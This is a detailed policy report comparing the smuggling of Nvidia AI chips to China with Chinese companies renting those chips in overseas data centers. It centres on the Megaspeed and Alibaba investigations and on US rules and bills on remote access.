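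| What law the parties break | US export and smuggling laws, or fraud laws elsewhere; sellers, brokers and shippers are liable | None, on the narrow reading of the 2023 rule; on the broad reading, sellers and operators needed a license |
| What evidence investigators can get | Bank transfers, messages, customs filings, missing servers | Contracts, payment records and login records, mostly in the hands of foreign operators |

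A Chinese company has more secure access to smuggled chips than to rented ones, because no data center operator can cut it off and a new American rule would not remove chips it already has. But it has to pay for the hardware upfront, customs can seize the chips on the way, and Nvidia won't support them if they break down. A company that rents avoids those risks, and the operator makes much of the investment.

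Higher rents have also made smuggling more attractive relative to renting. The appliance maker that ordered 300 smuggled servers for $120 million was paying $50,000 per H100. Housing and powering each chip costs an owner perhaps another 25 cents an hour. At the market rent of October 2025, the buyer would have needed almost four years to recover the purchase price in saved rent, compared with a little over two at the rent of August 2026. These estimates exclude repairs and the risk of losing the shipment, and smugglers probably raised their prices too.

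#### Why the usual checks miss rentals

American export checks mostly test whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors visit a data center, compare serial numbers with the export records and check that the machines work. In the Super Micro case, an inspector who had switched on the replicas would have discovered the fraud.

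In a rental, the same inspector would find every server in its rack, running, with the right serial number. Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a test in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in a glass fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometers away, which rules out China. The test would expose most smuggled chips if their owners allowed it, but a chip that a Shanghai company rents in Johor would pass.

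To find a rental, an investigator has to look at who is using the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could check how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer, a new method that they say nobody yet uses for export control. They also treat regulation of cloud access under the EAR as a future possibility. They published the paper about three months before BIS said that its 2023 rule had covered rentals all along.

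An auditor could learn much more from an operator's records than prosecutors can usually learn about smugglers. A large lease generates years of invoices, payments and technical logs, and the customer's engineers are in regular contact with the operator. But most of these records are in countries where American investigators need the local government's help. Smuggling schemes that start in the United States leave messages, bank records and witnesses that American courts can reach. In the ALX case, for example, the US Department of Justice says agents searched the company's office and found messages about shipping through Malaysia on two seized phones. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have also sent subpoenas to Nvidia, which they regard as a witness.

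### Are leases larger than smuggling deals?

Whether renting is a larger route than smuggling, as is often said, depends on the year and on whether one compares individual deals or totals. Computing power is a fairer measure than dollar value, because a lease's value also includes years of electricity, staff and profit. Tencent's $7 billion lease is therefore not comparable with $2.5 billion of smuggled servers.

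| Deal or scheme | Route | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane cluster, 2024 | Renting | About 2,400 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, 2024 to 2025 | Smuggling | About 7,000 |
| Datasection's Osaka cluster, 2025 | Renting | About 11,500 |
| Earthmade Computer, 2023 to 2024 | Smuggling | About 13,000 |
| Super Micro servers, three weeks of 2025 | Smuggling | About 22,000 |
| Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance, 2026 | Renting | About 83,000 |
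| Tencent's lease from Oracle, 2026, cancelled | Renting | About 100,000 if the chips were H100s or H200s |
| Super Micro servers, all purchases, 2024 to 2025 | Smuggling | About 107,000 at most |

The chip counts for Earthmade and Super Micro are estimated from dollar values, at about $23,500 per H100-equivalent, and could be off by a third or more. Earthmade probably bought fewer chips than the table shows, because H100s cost more in 2023.

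In 2024, smuggling deals were larger than rentals. The Brisbane cluster, one of the largest known rentals that year apart from ByteDance's, was about a third of the size of Hao Global's purchase. The appliance maker's order for smuggled servers included as many chips as the Brisbane cluster. The failed Georgia order would have involved about 4,800 controlled chips if each server held eight.

By 2026 the largest rental deals had outgrown almost every known smuggling case. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would have about three times the computing power of five of the six American smuggling cases combined. Smaller leases are similar in size to the larger prosecuted cases. A Malaysian data center called A201, due to open in 2027, will hold Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals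 Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, which summarizes a New York Times report.

The Super Micro case is the exception, because the servers in the New York indictment are worth about $2.5 billion, roughly the same as the hardware in Aolani's plan. But the only figure prosecutors have given for servers that reached China is at least $510 million, about a fifth of what the buyer purchased. The indictment also covers many orders over two years, while Aolani's plan is for one customer. ALX, too, made at least 20 shipments to move a fairly small number of chips. Comparing one lease with one criminal case therefore makes individual smuggling deals look bigger than they were.

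At the start of 2026, neither route was clearly ahead in total computing power. The estimates for Johor and Batam imply that Chinese companies were renting about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated that 660,000 had been smuggled by then, and ChinaTalk's slightly later estimate was 452,000. By November 2026, Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million. On Epoch's figures, smugglers could have matched that only by bringing in almost as much in eleven months as in all previous years. That is possible, since newer chips are more powerful, but no published estimate suggests it.

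Individual leases have therefore been larger than individual smuggling deals since about 2025, and the total computing power rented has probably exceeded the total smuggled since some time in 2026. Before that, smuggling supplied at least as much computing power as renting, often in bigger deals. Undiscovered deals could change the comparison, since prosecutors know only about the smugglers they catch. Most of the rented total also depends on assumptions about who occupies a few buildings in Johor.

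### Why smugglers faced charges and operators faced a new rule

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, American prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful, meaning the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Smugglers tend to create evidence of that knowledge through their efforts to hide the shipments, such as inventing a brand, staging thousands of replica servers or telling each other to stop mentioning China. Some forms of concealment, such as lying to a federal inspector, are themselves crimes.

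Operators that rented out chips could offer a good defense. Law firms had published advice that the 2023 rule did not cover rentals, and BIS had not enforced the rule against rentals. Datasection announced its contracts to shareholders and said that the Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. A jury would be unlikely to find that such a company knew it was breaking the law, even if BIS's broad reading of the rule is correct. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, but it would have had to defend its broad reading after years of not enforcing it.

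Some renters hid their identities, including the Brisbane broker's anonymous customers and the Chinese developer that registered a company in Kuala Lumpur. Hiding a customer's identity can be evidence that someone expected trouble, but it doesn't make a lawful service an illegal export.

The law also treats smuggling and renting differently once a chip has left the United States. Under the principle that "the law follows the goods," which Avellar and Grunewald quote, a foreign reseller that sends a controlled chip on to China breaks American law even if it has never operated in the United States. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for that resale unless they had "knowledge" of it, which the EAR defines broadly. A rental involves no later shipment, so the US government had to either treat the original sale as a sale "for" the Chinese customer or write a rule about the service.

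Rules are also more effective against rentals than against smuggling. An operator keeps the chips it rents out and can stop serving a customer when the law changes, as Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent suggests. Once chips have been smuggled into China, the US government cannot recover them or switch them off, though prosecuting smugglers may deter further shipments.

Making the rule required a political decision that prosecuting smugglers did not. Officials who disagreed about rentals could still agree on prosecuting people who faked serial numbers. On the day of the joint statement, President Trump acknowledged that his treasury and commerce secretaries disagreed over how firmly to close the overseas data center loophole, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*. He said one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted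 a confrontation, and called both positions acceptable.

A company can also use both routes, keeping some of its servers for Chinese tenants and sending others to China. Its import records would look the same whether or not it sent any to China, but a count of the servers would show whether some were missing. American investigators began looking for such diversion at Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. Their criminal investigation had not led to any charges when the two departments announced it in their joint statement.

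## What does the Megaspeed case show about renting and diversion?

Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, by Bloomberg's count, and a company owned by Alibaba reportedly paid it large sums in advance. American investigators want to know whether Chinese customers only used Megaspeed's servers remotely or whether some of the servers went to China. By late November 2026, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed and Alibaba deny wrongdoing.

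### A gaming company's Singapore unit

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore unit of a Chinese gaming company with state investors. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, became managing director that month. In November 2023 ownership passed to a new Singapore company called Swiftdata, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Alice Huang left the board, and Tan Yong Pong joined it the same day. Tan, a Singaporean, is now the sole director of both companies.

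The headquarters test took effect that same month, and the company register suggested that both Megaspeed and its new parent were headquartered in Singapore. The timing may be a coincidence. Although Alice Huang had left the board, she was still chief executive when American officials interviewed her in June 2025. In November 2026 a reporter went to Swiftdata's registered address and found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

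Nvidia endorsed Megaspeed within four days of its launch in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, Nvidia's title for operators it endorses. By the end of 2024, it had seven subsidiaries in five countries. The top recipients of its shipments were Speedmatrix in Malaysia and PT Megaspeed International in Indonesia. The data centers in those two countries appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation.

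### What the purchase figures count

Reports of Megaspeed's purchases differ widely because reporters counted different things. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* repeats the New York Times figure, which started as a commitment Megaspeed made in 2024. Bloomberg counted imports. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* summarizes Megaspeed's internal contract records, which Reuters reviewed.

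| Amount | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | The New York Times | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed agreed in 2024 to buy over the next year, and reportedly bought |
| At least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported through affiliates from 2023 to November 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Reuters | Contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 110 internal approvals from 2024 and 2025 |

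The Reuters total may include orders that never arrived and may count some servers twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when a customer reserved them. Bloomberg's figure is so far the best guide to how much hardware Megaspeed received. At about $23,500 per H100-equivalent, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 196,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the computing power of ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani. The real number is probably lower because some of the money would have gone to networking and other equipment.

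### Alibaba's deposits

Some of the largest contracts involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba set up in July 2023 and owns through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Apex's accounts describe its business as "providing procurement activities". Reuters reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power across Southeast Asia.

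One entry in Megaspeed's records was a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both entries changed an existing agreement for computing services, so Apex seems to have been renting the systems rather than buying them. The price per system is almost the same in the two entries:

- $2,120,000,000 ÷ 615 = $3.45 million
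- $1,520,000,000 ÷ 440 = $3.45 million

Indosat paid about $3.1 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, so each of these systems was probably a similar rack. If so, the refundable deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware and worked much like a loan. Tencent, by comparison, was to pay Oracle about 30 percent of its lease upfront.

If both entries were for racks of 72, they would cover about 76,000 chips, or 175,000 H100-equivalents. But the records do not show who ultimately used the computing power, whether Chinese companies used it remotely, or whether any hardware went to China.

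The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Alibaba was a main customer of Megaspeed's cloud service in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). YTL said it supplied only colocation. That is compatible with the New York Times account, because Speedmatrix could have rented the space from YTL and sold the computing power to Alibaba.

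### Why a pledge is not ownership

On 18 June 2024, around the time Megaspeed was preparing to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips, Speedmatrix pledged some of its assets to Apex, including specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Apex could claim the assets only if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations in their contract. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to Malaysian corporate records that The Straits Times obtained.

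Suppose Apex paid $100 million in advance, and Speedmatrix spent it on servers but went bankrupt before supplying any computing power. A pledge would give Apex a prior claim to the servers, so it wouldn't have to compete with the other creditors for whatever was left. Any customer that paid so much upfront would want similar protection, so the pledge alone is not evidence of smuggling or even of an unusual rental.

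Speedmatrix owned the equipment until it defaulted. Under the headquarters test, lending a company money does not make the lender its parent. A supplier checking Speedmatrix's ownership would have found Megaspeed and then Swiftdata, both in Singapore. It would have needed a license to sell the chips to Apex, because Apex's ultimate parent is Alibaba.

The financial difference between the two sales could be small. If Apex paid for the servers, used all their computing power and had first claim on them, then Alibaba had most of the benefits and much of the risk, even though Speedmatrix owned them. A supplier that knew about such an arrangement would have had trouble arguing that the servers were not "for" a Chinese company, in the wording of the 2023 rule. Checking only share ownership would not have revealed the problem.

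Apex would also have had difficulty taking the chips if Speedmatrix defaulted, because transferring restricted chips to a company with a Chinese parent would probably have required a license, even if the chips stayed in the same building in Johor. Apex could instead have tried to sell them to a non-Chinese buyer and kept the money, so the pledge protected Alibaba's money better than its supply of computing power.

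Culper Research, an American short seller, drew attention to the pledge in May 2026 and alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The allegation calls for caution because Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. The deposit that Reuters later found makes the financing claim much more plausible, but paying a supplier in advance was not illegal.

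### Aivres, the server supplier

Aivres, the Silicon Valley company that supplied the racks for Indosat and Aolani, also exported billions of dollars of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, attributes this to earlier New York Times reporting. Aivres, not Nvidia, was responsible for checking whether the buyer counted as Chinese, because Aivres exported the finished servers.

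The New York Times described Aivres as the subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese firm. That firm is presumably Inspur, though Inspur reportedly owns only a third of Aivres's parent. The United States blacklisted six more Inspur companies in March 2025, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. American lawmakers disclosed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved chip sales to Aivres despite these ties.

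Aivres sometimes knew who would use its servers. For example, it helped Indosat secure INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer. If Aivres also knew that Apex was paying for Megaspeed's servers, the broad reading of the 2023 rule would have required it to get a license. It is not publicly known what Megaspeed told Aivres about its customers.

### Did any servers go to China?

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia to find out why it was buying so much. Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, which made American officials suspect that someone planned to ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. Unopened boxes are a weak sign of smuggling, since a company that buys $2 billion of hardware in a year may receive servers faster than it can install them.

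Nvidia said in 2025 that it had no evidence of diversion and that its own visits had found an ordinary commercial cloud. Those visits would not rule out missing servers unless someone compared the servers on site with all those Megaspeed had bought.

The strongest evidence of smuggling concerns a data center in Shanghai called the Yangtze River Delta Project. One company there, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and offered a rack of Nvidia hardware as collateral. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that it matched a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s.

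Several links connect the site to Megaspeed:

- Megaspeed used a picture of the project in 2024 to show investors its largest data center, which it placed in an unnamed country.
- Shanghai Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed and calls the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation".
- 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, acquired a sixth of Shanghai Kezhan in February 2024.
- A Tokyo company called NeXPower owns the rest of Kezhan, and the Chinese business publication Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls NeXPower.

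Kezhan also received an $11 million shipment by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as storage chassis, which are empty housings for parts, but used the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a chassis but consistent with the price of a server with Hopper chips. The shipment therefore probably contained about 42 such servers.

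Bloomberg did not identify the sender, and it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. It described three loans, worth 386 million yuan (around $55 million) in total, backed by restricted chips at companies linked to the site. That is about 1 percent of the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates imported. The loan documents cover only equipment used as collateral, so there may be much more at the site, but the public evidence does not suggest that most of Megaspeed's chips went there. Renting better explains the size of the company's purchases, especially given Apex's deposits.

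### Two governments investigate

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. This timeline comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, described in Legal 500's law-firm commentary *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The statement did not include Nvidia's reasons. Nvidia called Megaspeed an ordinary commercial cloud later that year, after it had decided to stop selling to it.

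Megaspeed may have kept getting chips after Nvidia's ban. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Biden administration official, said it kept buying them, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and the Indonesian subsidiary. In November 2025, five months into the ban, Speedmatrix received one baseboard for Nvidia chips. It could have been a spare part or come from a reseller, so it does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban.

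In April 2026 Nvidia applied for a license to sell more than 40,000 H200s directly to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. President Trump had allowed such sales to China in principle in December 2025. Nvidia said it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to the company. The application suggests that banning one company by name did little to keep Nvidia from dealing with the wider network.

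Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. If Megaspeed's servers stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent, its declarations about their destination would have been true.

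On 24 June 2025, BIS officials, accompanied by Singapore police, checked on shipments at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said this was how it first learned of American interest in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). But The New York Times had reported that American officials raised concerns about Megaspeed with Singapore and Malaysia after the September 2024 visit. The two accounts conflict unless the earlier warning went to a different part of Singapore's government.

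Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offense relating to the server declarations, and let her leave. They also gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because they judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. The police were still investigating the company and six other people in November 2026, but none of the six had been in Singapore since the investigation began.

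The ministry complained that the United States had given it limited help, particularly in getting information from Super Micro. Super Micro said it had always answered Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to Soha's *Megaspeed, Singapore nói rõ về các vụ việc liên quan Alice Huang* (2026). Without records from suppliers and the countries where servers ended up, Singapore could not establish whether a declaration was false.

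The US Justice Department took over the criminal side of the American case after the June 2025 check. Mint reported that on 16 November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". By then, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to count all its chips and review its compliance.

### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand) and Apex. Two weeks earlier, reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, had increased political pressure to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained publicly that Megaspeed was not yet on the list. The additions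 were the first since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*.

BIS said there was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorized uses or users. That is a much lower standard than proof that they had done so. The agency did not name the products or the recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

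The wording could also cover renting, since a Chinese company using a chip in Johor might count as an unauthorized user even if the chip stayed there. BIS had said a week earlier that its 2023 rule covered such rentals, and it listed Apex, whose known role was to pay for computing power. Alibaba disputed the decision and said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Alibaba's statement could be true under the narrow reading of the 2023 rule, even if Alibaba had rented every chip Megaspeed owned.

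MSFusion, another of the seven, denied that Megaspeed or its subsidiaries had any stake in it, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Megaspeed's accounts listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company. The accounts and the denial could both have been accurate when they were made.

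BIS will normally refuse licenses for sales to the seven companies. But McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases, because BIS had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because sales of the most advanced chips already require a license wherever the chips are made, and BIS will now probably refuse it. Without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made chips.

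The listing does not make Megaspeed give up servers it already has, though spare parts will be harder to get. Malaysia's response may therefore affect existing rentals more directly. Its investment authority said it would advise all data center operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If YTL or another landlord followed that advice, Speedmatrix could still own the chips but lose the power and network connections its customers depend on.

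In June 2025, Malaysia had treated renting chips to Chinese customers as a commercial decision. Its trade ministry later said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix to operate in the country, and began working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of the chips it imported.

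## How did governments respond before November 2026?

In October 2023 BIS asked the public what it should do about rentals of computing power. Over the next three years, American officials proposed one rule, published and abandoned another, shelved a third in draft and issued two sets of guidance. None of these clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips abroad for commercial work, and the countries that hosted the chips had no law against it either. The Chinese government wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but its limits on installing Nvidia chips in China gave them another reason to rent abroad.

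### Identifying the customers of American clouds

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including the customers' ultimate owners. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS based the proposal on emergency powers against foreign hackers, so it did not have to settle whether selling computing time counts as an export.

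The proposal would have produced information about rentals without banning them. Oracle, for example, could have kept renting H100s to ByteDance, though it might have had to report some of the training. The intermediaries that supplied Amazon accounts to Chinese universities would have had to check who was using the accounts. An independent operator in Johor would have had no new duties. BIS had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025.

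### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Japan, Australia and 16 other close allies had no limit. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and most of the rest of the world each had a quota of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

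790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times the doubled quota.

American cloud companies could get approval to import chips outside these quotas, but they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one restricted country. This limit would have been a serious problem for Oracle, which was serving ByteDance from Johor. To fill a 650-megawatt site there with AI chips, Oracle would have needed more than 9,000 megawatts of AI data centers worldwide. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to hurt the business case for many colocation operators with large projects in restricted countries, and named Johor among the places at risk.

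Smaller rentals would mostly have continued. A company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's quota, enough for 200 servers with eight chips each. Datasection would probably have faced no quota, because it is a Japanese company with clusters in Osaka and Sydney. According to Tan, the rule also took only limited steps to restrict cloud access, so an operator that obtained chips could probably still have rented many of them to Chinese customers.

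On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials said it was too bureaucratic and insulted friendly countries by ranking them below others.

### The guidance of May 2025

On the same day, BIS issued guidance about training AI models for Chinese customers. It warned chip sellers that they might need a license if they knew both that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also listed "red flags" that should prompt a seller to ask more questions before shipping.

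For example, a Malaysian operator might have ordered 1,000 B200s for a Chinese customer that wanted to train a shopping assistant. Under the guidance, the seller had reason to ask about the customer's plans, but it did not need a license for that use. It needed one only if it learned, or had good reason to think, that the model was for weapons or military intelligence. Sellers would rarely learn that about a general-purpose language model, because a developer may train it for consumers and an army may adopt it later.

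This guidance is hard to reconcile with BIS's later position that its 2023 rule had always covered rentals. If sellers already needed a license whenever an operator planned to rent the chips to a Chinese company, BIS had little reason to single out training for military purposes.

### A shelved draft, a memo and a review

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft was mainly a response to smuggling, but licenses would also have let BIS restrict who could use the chips remotely.

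A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described his preferred policy to Congress. Allies would be able to buy AI chips if an approved American company operated the data center and an approved American cloud provider controlled the computing power, according to Kaohoon International's *Washington Tightens Nvidia Shipment to Malaysia and Thailand to Curb China Access*. Under that policy, Oracle could have stayed in Johor, while Aolani would have struggled to get chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. The department eventually shelved the draft.

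On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The headquarters test had required this since November 2023, but Asia Times' *Nvidia GPU crackdown hits China-linked Southeast Asia data centers* described the guidance as closing a one-year-old loophole. The discrepancy probably stems from the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the part of the EAR that contained the headquarters test. When BIS stopped enforcing the new text in May 2025, some sellers may have concluded that the test no longer applied.

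The memo did not restrict renting. A Chinese company that could no longer buy servers through its Singapore subsidiary could lease the same servers from a non-Chinese operator, so the memo probably increased demand for leases. The memo also made Nvidia more cautious about its customers. By July, Nvidia had cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half after closer checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Small AI cloud companies failed the initial review most often, but they could reapply after making changes.

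American officials turned their attention back to rentals after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that month. The White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand, without coordinating with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to compile two lists of countries, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report from August 2026. One list covered countries with black markets that supplied chips to China, and the other covered countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. Enforcement staff normally investigate violations, but most people thought these rentals were legal.

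### The Remote Access Security Act

It was also unclear whether BIS had the power to regulate rentals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control the export, reexport and transfer of items. For almost twenty years, cloud companies had planned their compliance on the understanding that selling computing power was none of these, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

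The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the list. The bill defines remote access, in part, as a foreign person's access through a network connection to an item under American jurisdiction, according to a Congressional Research Service summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Commerce Department could require a license for such access if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

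Under the existing law, BIS can restrict a Shanghai developer's rental in Johor only through its controls on the chips, for example by arguing that the seller shipped them "for" the developer. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the developer's use of the chips, regardless of when the operator bought them or what it told the seller. BIS could do the same for chips in Texas, which were never exported. It could also fine or prosecute cloud companies in the United States or abroad that broke the rules. But the bill would not prohibit any rental by itself, because BIS would first have to write regulations.

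Republican Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill in April 2025, after an earlier version had passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored a Senate version. The Senate sent both versions to its Banking Committee and had passed neither by early December 2026. Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

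Similar provisions may pass sooner in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Lawmakers wanted the bill to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the White House had added provisions to that act covering Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

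On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the package. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. The agreed version included language on remote access that McCormick supported. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and how closely that language followed the Remote Access Security Act was not yet public.

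#### Why Washington waited

Supporters of the bill said it made little sense to ban the sale of a chip but let people in China use it over the internet. They also thought rentals weakened the American position in trade talks, since Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips its companies can already use. Tan gives several arguments for waiting, some of which have held up better than others.

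Some officials may have thought the United States could use a ban on rentals only once and should save it until Chinese AI became more threatening. But while the United States waited, Chinese companies could train models and sign leases for several more years. Tan also questioned whether the rentals were large enough to matter, citing the 2,300 chips in Indonesia. The leases reported later in 2026 made that objection much weaker.

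The evidence for the risk of retaliation was stronger. In 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. China responded to that rule and to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets and weapons. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

Tan also raises the possibility that American intelligence agencies may gather intelligence on Chinese customers of American clouds, since surveillance law lets them collect information on foreigners from American providers. That could be a reason not to restrict Oracle's rentals, but it is little reason to allow rentals from a small operator in Kuala Lumpur or Tokyo.

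Another concern was that checks on customers would make American chips less convenient and lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese ones. This was unlikely to happen on a large scale in the short term, because Chinese manufacturers had very few AI chips to spare for export. Nvidia made a broader version of the argument and, according to The Information, was among the strongest opponents of limits on overseas access.

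### Pressure without a rule

Nvidia publicly defended the rentals in March 2026, after the report of Aolani's plan for ByteDance. It said the export rules were designed to let companies build and run clouds outside the restricted countries, according to Tom's Hardware. A few months later, it reportedly began asking operators to limit their Chinese business.

Starting in the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales representatives and regional managers told operators verbally that at least 51 percent of their services had to go to customers outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The requirement applied worldwide, but only to future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.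 China's foreign ministry said it hoped all parties would treat Chinese companies fairly.

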